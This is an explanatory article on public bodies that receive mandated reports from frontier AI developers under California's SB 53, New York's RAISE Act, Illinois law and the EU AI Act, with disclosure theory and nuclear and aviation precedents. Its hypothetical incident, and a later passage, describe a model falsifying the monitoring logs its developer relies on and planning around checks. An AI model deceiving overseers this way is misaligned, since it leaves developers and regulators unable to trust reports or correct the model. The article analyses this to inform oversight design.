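# Independent oversight bodies that receive reports from frontier AI developers

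## What an oversight body is and what developers report to it

An oversight body for frontier AI is a public authority that receives legally required reports from the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of these bodies also assess what they receive. They are new. California's reporting law, the first of its kind in an American state, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules under its AI Act. In all of these places, officials cannot watch most of the work the rules concern, because it takes place on the companies' own computers.

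### What goes on inside a frontier developer

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company trains the model by feeding it large amounts of text, code and images and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The laws measure the size of this computation, called a training run, by counting arithmetic operations. California's statute, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 operations.

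A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. If a developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and carries most of the duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions almost word for word.

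Release, which both statutes call deployment, means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for testing does not count. Before release, the company can use the model itself to write software or run experiments. This internal use can last for months and need not end in a release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that a developer might keep a model in-house to produce intellectual property and sell only that. They added that a model can also pose risks before release because thieves can steal it.

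An official outside the company can use the released product and read what the company has published, but she cannot see how much computing power went into training, which safety tests the model failed during development, or what the company's engineers now let an unreleased successor do unsupervised. She may not even be able to establish that the law applies to the company. California's legislature apparently recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify which developers they cover.

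The developer does not see everything either, so an honest report can leave out a dangerous capability that nobody at the company has found yet. Anderljung and colleagues collected cases in which users found things about a model that its makers had missed. One user discovered, years after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Others found that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

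### Who else examines developers

An oversight body is backed by a statute that requires developers to report to it and penalizes them for failing to report or making false statements. This distinguishes it from several other institutions that examine frontier models, which news coverage tends to confuse with regulators. California gave the job to its Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. New York created an office for it inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

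A government testing institute employs scientists who run experiments on models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. Companies give it access by agreement, and it has no legal power to demand a model or fine a developer. Its staff may well understand a model better than any regulator does. New York is trying to give its regulator some of that expertise. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state's office review companies' safety frameworks.

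Private auditors are firms that a developer hires to check its conduct against a standard or its own promises. The contract, or the law behind it, determines what they can see. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, once a year from 2028, and the results will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*).

Courts are the last to get involved. In New York, the attorney general must sue to obtain the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A judge then decides, on the evidence both sides present, whether the company broke the law. An oversight body with enough staff can follow a developer continuously from one quarter to the next, which nobody expects a court to do.

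### The five kinds of report

Taken together, the laws may require a developer to produce five documents.

- A registration or notice. The developer makes itself, or its model, known to the body. New York's version is a disclosure statement with the company's names, offices, principal owners and contact people, which the company renews at least every two years. California has no such filing. The EU's AI Act instead requires a notice about the model, triggered by the amount of computing power used in training.
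- A safety framework. This is the developer's standing document, covering all its frontier models, on how it looks for severe risks and what it will do when it finds one.
- A model report. It deals with one model and its tests, risks and safeguards, and comes out when the model does. Companies usually fold it into what they call a system card.
- An internal-use risk summary. Here the developer periodically summarises, in confidence, its assessments of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models.
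- An incident report. The developer describes a particular event, within a deadline. American statutes speak of a "critical safety incident" and the EU of a "serious incident".

The American laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

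The five documents reach the regulator in different ways. In California and New York, the developer posts its framework and model reports on its own website, where the regulator and the public can read them. It sends internal-use summaries and incident reports directly to the state office, and both states exempt these from public-records requests. The public can therefore read how a company describes its methods and finished products, but only a small number of officials see its accounts of what happens before release and what has gone wrong.

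### One model, from training to incident

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue and laboratories in San Francisco and New York decides to train its first frontier model in 2027, when both states' laws will apply.

The run is due to start on 1 February. New York bars large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the company files one in January and pays its share of the office's running costs. It also needs a safety framework on its website, since neither statute sets a grace period. Neither state requires a report on the run itself. New York's statute requires only information about the company in the disclosure statement, although the office may ask for more.

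In May the training ends and the company's engineers begin using the model to write code and run experiments. In June the company lends it to an outside testing firm. Neither step is a release, so no model report is due. But if the company has assessed the catastrophic risks of its internal use, it must send a summary to both California and New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, gives New York's deadline as 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, which for April to June means 30 July. California's default is every three months. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule in California by informing the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

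The company releases the model on 1 September. By that day, it must publish its model report online, with summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither state requires the company to wait for approval.

On 10 November, engineers discover that the model, while working on the company's own systems, has been falsifying the logs used by its monitoring software. They conclude that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception has hurt nobody, but it still counts as a critical safety incident, the only one of the four kinds in the statutes that requires no actual harm. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report is due on 13 November. California allows 15 days from discovery, until 25 November. If the engineers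 had seen an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

The first report can be brief: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. The company may amend it later. Members of the public can also report a suspected incident in either state, but an outsider would be unlikely to find doctored logs on a private server.

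The statutes would not require an incident report if the engineers had seen the same behaviour in a test they had designed to provoke it. They probably would not require one either if the model had broken into a stranger's computers without deceiving its developer, injuring anyone or causing enormous damage. A case like this occurred in 2026. If the company heavily retrains the model to fix the fault and releases the new version, it must produce a new model report.

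### Where the design came from

Anderljung and colleagues set out the case for reporting duties in 2023, when no such law existed. The 24 contributors came from universities and research institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a note in the paper says that not all of them endorsed every claim. They started from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail against determined users, and a model can spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. Rules that apply only where a model is put to use, such as in a hospital or bank, would come too late for all three.

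"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, visibility for regulators, and a means of enforcing the standards. Visibility would come from registration and reporting by developers, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines and, for the highest-risk activities only, a required licence to release a model or even to train one. Reporting supports both standard-setting and enforcement, because regulators who do not understand the technology may regulate the wrong things, and they cannot punish breaches they do not know about.

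The paper describes how regulation could go wrong. Premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology or burden research that makes models safer. Reports containing sensitive details would be targets for theft. If the regulator lacks expertise, the company's greater knowledge can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too loose for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggested looking at computing power, and a footnote gives 10^26 operations as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. The three American states now use that number.

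The second source is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The resulting report backs no particular bill but offers principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommends that companies publish information about their systems, to clear standards, because the industry had not settled on norms of openness by itself. Others should then be able to check the companies' claims, with the help of third-party evaluations, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. The legislature drew on the report, and one of the findings at the start of SB 53 repeats one of its principles nearly verbatim.

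According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. This arrangement is meant mainly to produce evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and a reporting law lets them learn in the meantime.

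SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Developers write their own frameworks and must then comply with them. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the statute requires it only to keep the internal-use summaries secure, not to assess them. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any. Illinois went further by requiring audits.

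### The regimes in December 2026

Most of these reporting systems are not yet operating. New York has opened its registration portal, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's first provisions take effect the same day, but they cover little more than disclosure statements and a ban on false statements. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the framework, model reports, audits and incident reports as starting in 2028.

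| Jurisdiction | Oversight body | Law | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act | Yes |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Yes |
| New York | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | SB 315 | No, in stages from 1 January 2027 |
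| Australia | None with legal duties yet | Proposal only | No |

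## What theory predicts when the regulated firm writes the report

Since about 1980, economists have built mathematical models of similar situations, in which one party has information that another must act on and wants to influence what the other does. Legal scholars have studied cases where the party that must act is a government agency. This research predicts what a self-interested company would do under certain assumptions. It doesn't establish whether those assumptions hold for a frontier developer, and several probably don't.

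### When silence counts against the firm

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does, and suggests that a regulated firm is in the same position with its regulator. The salesman can reveal or hide any of several facts about the product, but he cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. He always wants the buyer to buy more, and the buyer knows it.

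Suppose five developers have each run a safety test scored from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring), each got a different score, and none has to publish. If all five keep quiet, an official can only assume the average, 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 look better if they publish, so they do. The official now knows that the silent ones have a 1, a 2 and a 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and the official can infer its score.

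Milgrom proves this in a general form. In equilibrium, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the decision, because the buyer treats anything missing as bad news. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman, who made it a year earlier.

If the result carried over to frontier AI, lawmakers would hardly need to require model reports. But it depends on demanding conditions. The official must be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom admits to assuming an extreme form of this, since his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No official has a list of the tests a developer has run. Disclosure must also have no downside, but publishing a detailed test result can help a competitor or a terrorist.

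The theory also requires that the official's suspicion hurt the company. A buyer who suspects the worst buys less, but an official in California or New York cannot hold back a model's release because of such suspicions. Customers and investors could react to a gap in a published model report, but they never see the confidential summaries of internal use.

Milgrom also mentions a possible outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He sets it aside because no sensible buyer would ignore precise information about what he is buying. But an understaffed office with a backlog of filings might ignore even precise reports.

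### When officials cannot check the claim

Some statements in a report are impossible to verify, such as a company's judgement that the risk from its internal use is low. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two families by whether statements can be verified. In Milgrom's family, people can withhold information but not lie. The other family covers cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. It goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which found that the informed party will reveal only a range that contains the truth.

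Suppose, for example, that a model's true risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants precautions that exactly match the risk, and the company wants them lower by a fixed amount, b. The company can't credibly report the exact risk, because if the official believed its numbers, the company would always subtract b from the true value.

Coarse reports can still be informative. Suppose the company chooses between "low" and "high", and the official responds to each word with precautions at the midpoint of the range it covers. The company must be indifferent between the two words at the boundary between their ranges, which puts the boundary at ½ + 2b. If b is 0.1, the company says "low" for every risk up to 0.7. If b is 0.05, the company can credibly use three words, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary between "low" and "high"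 is at 1, so the company says "low" whatever the risk is and the official learns nothing.

This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and fixed mistakes in the proof of the main theorem, which still holds. In the example, the most reassuring word covers the widest range, so the official hears it most often and learns the least from it.

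Reports under the AI laws fall somewhere between the two families of models. The statutes penalize false statements, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that "we consider the risk low" was false, and would find it much easier to disprove "the model completed 43 of 100 tasks in this test". An oversight body that asks for checkable facts like the test score, with enough detail for someone to repeat the test, moves the report closer to Milgrom's model, in which readers can at least notice silence and evasion.

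### Whether to report an incident

A company that cares only about money reports an incident if reporting costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it. That expected penalty is p × F, where p is the chance that a whistleblower, a victim or an inspection exposes the concealment, and F is the penalty if that happens.

Suppose a firm has a turnover of $20 billion and the probability p that it is fined for concealment is 0.3. If the fine F is $1 million, the expected penalty is $0.3 million. If F is 3% of turnover, or $600 million, the expected penalty is $180 million. American AI laws cap fines at fixed amounts closer to $1 million, while the EU ties its fines to turnover.

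Now suppose reporting would cost this firm $5 million in engineers' and lawyers' time and a delayed launch. With the $1 million penalty, the firm conceals the incident. Better detection would not change that, because even certain discovery would cost the firm less than reporting. With the $600 million penalty, the firm reports if the chance of discovery is above about 0.8%.

The calculation leaves out some factors that favour reporting, such as the consciences of the firm's staff and the damage to its reputation if a cover-up becomes public. It also leaves out lawsuits. Let L be the damages the firm expects to pay to people harmed by the incident, and suppose the same lawsuits follow if somebody else uncovers the incident. Reporting then costs $5 million plus L, while concealing costs p × (F + L). Liability always makes concealment more attractive, because a firm that conceals escapes the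 lawsuits 70% of the time. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Expected damages (L) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing if F = 1 | Expected cost of concealing if F = 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 180 |
| 100 | 105 | 30.3 | 210 |
| 300 | 305 | 90.3 | 270 |

If the firm faces $300 million in court damages, it does better to conceal the incident under either penalty. Under the larger penalty, concealment becomes the better choice once damages exceed $250 million. A law that secures reports of minor incidents may therefore fail to secure reports of incidents that hurt many people, although those are also harder to hide, which raises p.

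A legislature can weaken this effect by keeping reports confidential, as California and New York do. Safe-harbour proposals would go further and protect the company that reports, which would leave people who might have sued it somewhat worse off. Reports of near misses should be easier to collect, since few people have grounds to sue over an event that harmed nobody.

### Why firms that confess should pay less

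In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out what the state should charge a party that admits to causing harm. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and fines the guilty an amount s. Someone who confesses pays r instead and avoids the examination. The guilty confess if r is no more than p × s. If the authority sets r at exactly that level, causing harm costs the same on average as it would without the option to confess, so the option gives nobody a new reason to cause harm.

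Suppose 20 of 100 firms have spilled a chemical. An authority that examines 30% of the firms and fines offenders $10 million will examine 30 firms, catch about six offenders and collect $60 million. Now suppose it offers a reduced fine of $3 million to any firm that comes forward. All 20 confess and pay a total of $60 million, and the authority examines only 30% of the other 80, or 24 firms. It also learns of 20 spills instead of six, which may matter more to a safety regulator than the savings. Kaplow and Shavell note in passing that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

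The discount in this example is 70%. In general it is 1 − p, so the worse an authority is at finding violations, the larger the discount it must offer. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small for this reason. A full amnesty would be too generous, because firms that can confess without penalty have less reason to take precautions.

The AI statutes differ from this model because they mostly penalize failing to report or reporting falsely, not the incident itself. But developers must also comply with their own safety frameworks, and an honest incident report might show that a developer violated its framework. The same reasoning suggests a lower penalty for violations that the developer discloses.

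When the model is extended to several kinds of harm, the authority should most often examine the parties that report no harm, and never those that admit to the worst. An oversight body has other reasons to study a serious incident closely, because it wants to learn from it. But to catch concealment, it should look at the developers that have reported nothing. California's duty to review incident reports directs officials' attention to the companies that have already come forward.

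Kaplow and Shavell also considered mistakes in the examinations. If officials examine half the firms and miss 40% of the violations at those firms, the chance of discovering a violation is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If they missed 90%, the chance would be 0.05, and the expected penalty for our firm under the 3% rule would fall from $180 million to $30 million. For an oversight body, hiring people who can recognize a problem in a developer's records therefore does as much for honest reporting as doubling inspections.

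### Letting firms write their own plans

So far the law has required the company to report facts, but in the safety framework the company also decides how it will manage its risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies this kind of rule, under which the state requires firms to plan for a public goal but lets them choose how to meet it. It draws its cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and contrasts the approach with rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance.

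The approach understandably appeals to people who write AI laws. Officials can prescribe a technology only if they know which one works, and they can set a level of performance only if they can measure it. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney. The developer knows its systems best, so lawmakers have reason to let it write the plan.

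The drawback, Coglianese and Lazer wrote in a working paper two years earlier, is that policy choices move from the government to the firm. They concluded that regulators have to step in at several stages of production and that people disagree about what good management is. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, calls the government in this role a "meta-regulator", which directs organizations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether their management is adequate. A developer that writes a vague framework and follows it has complied with its own plan, and only an official who can reject a poor plan could make it do better.

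When a firm's plan or conduct falls short, the state must decide how severely to respond. The best-known answer is the pyramid of sanctions in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because firms know the penalties can escalate. The regulator can then keep a cooperative relationship with firms that mean well and save its harshest measures for those that don't.

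This depends on the regulator noticing when a firm stops cooperating, which is difficult if the regulator's main evidence is the firm's own reports. The regulator also needs sanctions at every level, because if it can only send letters or go to court, it will mostly send letters.

### When officials receive too much

A law that demands more information to solve these problems can backfire, as Wagner (2010) explains in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. She observed that American administrative law does little to make participants filter what they send to agencies, and that they have incentives to send too much. In a shorter version a year later, she added that some rules courts had refined to keep decisions in the open also encourage participants to flood agencies with complex material, until only the best-informed insiders can follow what the agency is doing.

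Wagner calls this information capture. Capture usually refers to the classic account, summarized by Engstrom (2013), in which an industry with a great deal at stake organizes better than the scattered public and gets its way. In Wagner's account, an honest and independent agency can lose control simply because it cannot keep up with the material it has to read.

Milgrom also analysed a version of his sales game in which the buyer can take in only k of a larger number of facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the k most favourable ones. If a developer has 200 test results and an official has time to read ten, she gets the ten best. She can infer that the other 190 are no better than the worst of those ten, but she can't tell whether they are almost as good or terrible. Her suspicion no longer forces the developer to reveal the rest, because she wouldn't have time to read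 them even if the developer had nothing to hide.

Wagner's evidence concerns administrative law in general and long predates the regulation of frontier AI, but the problem she describes seems likely to arise there too. An oversight body could reduce it by choosing the ten results itself, ideally after the tests are finished, or by requiring all developers to report the same few measures in the same format.

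### The case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. He defines supervision as wide access to information combined with discretion over how to respond, so an official who can choose what to look at already has part of what he recommends. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. If they find something worrying, they might offer informal advice, require a change, delay a product or begin formal enforcement.

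Wills argues that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules might cost a lot and prevent little. The technology also changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. But a government that does nothing will be unprepared if the risks prove real. Supervisors could spend the early years learning and spreading good safety practices between companies, and become stricter if the evidence justified it.

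He would have the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would first send supervisors regular reports, and they would then ask about anything that looked odd. In extreme cases they could revoke a licence. They could also find out about unannounced models that a developer uses internally.

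This would restore some of the conditions that the disclosure models depend on. A supervisor can ask what is missing from a report, and a company that answers evasively can expect closer attention. Wills also expects companies to volunteer more once they see that openness leads to lighter supervision.

A voluntary version would be weaker. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts between laboratories and their overseers, but concedes that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licences, compulsory reports and sanctions.

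In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. He believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The first condition is the hardest to establish in 2026 because most of the reporting laws have barely begun to operate, so nobody can yet say that they have failed. The third depends on whom the government can hire. Wills acknowledges that agencies often won't match industry salaries and hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good people anyway. That may work for a small team, but he doesn't show that it will.

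The main objection to discretion is that it invites capture and is hard to hold to account. Wills himself lists the danger that supervisors will become too deferential, especially when the companies can offer them much better-paid jobs. Engstrom describes a newer idea in the literature, cognitive or cultural capture, in which officials gradually come to think like the industry. Even without bribery, a supervisor who sits in a developer's meetings for years may adopt its sense of which risks are acceptable.

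Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a supervisor were too lenient. A journalist can compare two dates to see whether a company missed a fixed legal deadline, but has nothing to compare when a supervisor decides after a confidential meeting that no action is necessary. The same secrecy would protect a supervisor who treated a company too harshly, and Wills warns of arbitrary decisions as well as lenient ones. He adds that the supervisor's task could gradually expand beyond the gravest risks and that its files would attract hackers.

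Still, capture can happen under reporting laws even though they give officials less discretion. An agency that depends on the company to explain its reports can also come to see things the company's way, and it has fewer means of checking. A legislature could also combine fixed public duties with supervision by keeping the deadlines and published reports, which outsiders can enforce by complaining, and giving supervisors discretion over the rest.

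### When the developer does not know either

All of this assumes that the company knows the truth and decides how much to share. Frontier AI developers often don't know it, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it. It therefore proposes tying scrutiny to the amount of computing power, which a developer can know in advance.

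The disclosure result weakens if the seller may be uninformed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so when he is silent, the buyer cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or learned nothing. Some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

A developer can withhold a bad result more safely when more tests are inconclusive, because its silence is then weaker evidence of danger. Suppose there are 100 developers, and half have dangerous models. If every test gave a clear answer, the 50 with safe models would publish, and the official would know that the silent 50 had dangerous ones. If 40% of tests are inconclusive for both safe and dangerous models, 30 developers publish good results and 70 stay silent. Fifty of those 70 have dangerous models, so a silent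 developer has a 71% chance of having one. If 80% of tests are inconclusive, that chance falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% the official started with.

A developer can even benefit from not knowing about incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline does not start until the company has reason to believe there was an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will find fewer incidents to report, and to outsiders its record will look like a careful company's. Kaplow and Shavell noted a version of this problem, in which a firm may not realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. A bigger fine for concealment does nothing about an incident that nobody at the company has noticed, so the law would have to require the monitoring and testing themselves.

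Even supervisors with access to every document at a company cannot learn of a capability that appears in none of them, so they would have to run experiments or order the company to run them. The company's records may also be unreliable for a reason that no older theory considered. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a frontier model, unlike anything regulators have dealt with before, may be able to read the check and plan around it. If a model has falsified the logs that its developer relies on, the developer can mislead the regulator while reporting in good faith.

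Escalation and gradual learning have a further weakness here, because both assume that society survives its early mistakes well enough to correct them. Kaplow and Shavell assumed that the largest possible fine is at least as great as the harm, to exclude the case in which the authority should examine everyone. They said that their main results don't depend on this assumption. A catastrophe caused by AI could easily cost more than any developer owns, which makes the excluded case relevant. Examining everyone would be less absurd for frontier AI than for motorists or chemical users because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs in 2025, and only once or twice a year.

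## What happened in nuclear power, aviation and banking

For decades, American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking have read reports from firms that understand their own operations better than the regulators do. After serious failures, investigators obtained files from both the firms and the regulators. Their findings let readers compare what a firm knew, what it told the regulator and what the regulator did about it.

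### Reactors and the inspectors who work beside them

In 1954, when the nuclear power industry barely existed, Congress made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating it. Critics came to doubt that the commission would be strict about reactors it wanted built. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts contradicted its position that reactors' emergency cooling systems were adequate. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave research and development to a new energy agency, and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The split removed a conflict of interest, but the NRC still depended on operators for information as much as its predecessor had.

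An operator reports a serious event twice. It first telephones the NRC, within an hour if it has declared an emergency and within four or eight hours for less urgent events. According to NRC training material, the reporting rules are meant to help with emergency response and to let plants learn from operating experience.

Nuclear plant operators must submit a written report, called a licensee event report, within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, they must report any shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to its licence, and most breaches of those limits. They must also report any event that could have stopped a safety system from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat or containing its radioactivity. The duty therefore covers near misses, most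 of which fall outside California's and New York's AI laws. Some exceptions reduce the number of reports. For example, an operator generally need not report one failed pump if a working backup could have done the job, or a safety system that started up as a planned part of a test.

The report must let an engineer who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, understand the whole event. The operator gives the times, the cause of each failure or human error if known, and how the problem was discovered. It lists the make and model of each failed part, any other equipment that could have done the same job, and earlier similar events at the plant. It also describes its plans to prevent a repeat and names an employee the NRC can call. If the event is unusually complex, the NRC can demand more information in writing. An AI developer's first incident report in California or New York can leave out nearly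 all of these details.

Operators now file these reports in the low hundreds each year. The NRC publishes them, so engineers at other plants can read them, but it does not vouch for them. The NRC's *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, a page listing reports that may point to defective parts, warns that the information comes from the operator and that the agency has not verified a defect in the legal sense.

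The NRC adopted the present rule in 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the meltdown, led by John Kemeny, drew attention to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident. A relief valve had stuck open there, and the operators had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody gave the crew at Three Mile Island a clear warning, and they made the same mistake with their reactor near full power.

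The NRC keeps its own staff at every plant to check what operators tell it. There are about 150 of these resident inspectors, according to a December 2022 NRC background paper, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the operator has fixed the problems it has recorded. Plant employees can bring them safety concerns. The agency tried the idea in 1974 and launched the full programme in 1978, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

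To guard against cultural capture, the NRC limits inspectors to seven years at any one plant. Inspectors must tell their managers about earlier relationships with plant staff. Most inspectors live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees.

The seven-year limit is a compromise, since inspectors also learn more about a plant the longer they stay. In 1997 the limit was five years. NRC staff (1997) thought it had helped keep inspectors objective, but they wrote about balancing objectivity against experience and were preparing to test a seven-year limit. Another paper published by the NRC lists other considerations, including the hardship of moving a family and whether a plant needs continuity or a fresh look. In June, the NRC (2026) issued instructions for fuel facilities that add a simple way to help inspectors stay objective, which is to send each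 resident to inspect another site for at least a week a year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can cite an operator for violations, fine it or order it to shut down, but it nearly missed one of the most serious problems since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and its staff had suspected cracks at plants of this type. They drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but the company argued for more time and the agency let it run until February 2002.

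The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. He also thought the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting, although the law required the operator to provide reasonable assurance of safety. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid $28 million. On-site inspectors had not protected the agency from false statements about a part of the reactor that nobody could see while it was running.

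### Confidential reports from pilots

In aviation, often only the pilot, controller or mechanic who made a mistake knows about it, and that person could lose a licence by admitting it. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), a safety newsletter.

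The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes their violations, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the agency's explanation that it asked NASA to take over because its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation and no power to punish anyone. The FAA paid for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

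NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the staff, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, handle a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days and may phone the sender. After the analysis, they return the strip with the sender's name as proof of filing, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. Some of the anonymized reports go into a public database. If a report describes a current hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, the staff alert whoever can fix it.

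If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still make a finding, but it will not fine the person who holds the returned strip or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the person sent the report within 10 days and the FAA has not found any other violation by them in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. These limits partly answer Kaplow and Shavell's concern that a full amnesty makes people careless.

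The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, 8,841 a month in 2023, and usually more than 10,000 a month by April 2026. From more than 2.3 million reports in total, the staff have issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. In 2023 it passed on a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport answered that the area already met the standards, but agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. NASA says such reports also contributed considerably to the national "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

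The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. It fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a similar programme, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The review suggests that the season, better safety and lower participation could each have contributed. A regulator would have just as much trouble explaining a fall in AI incident reports.

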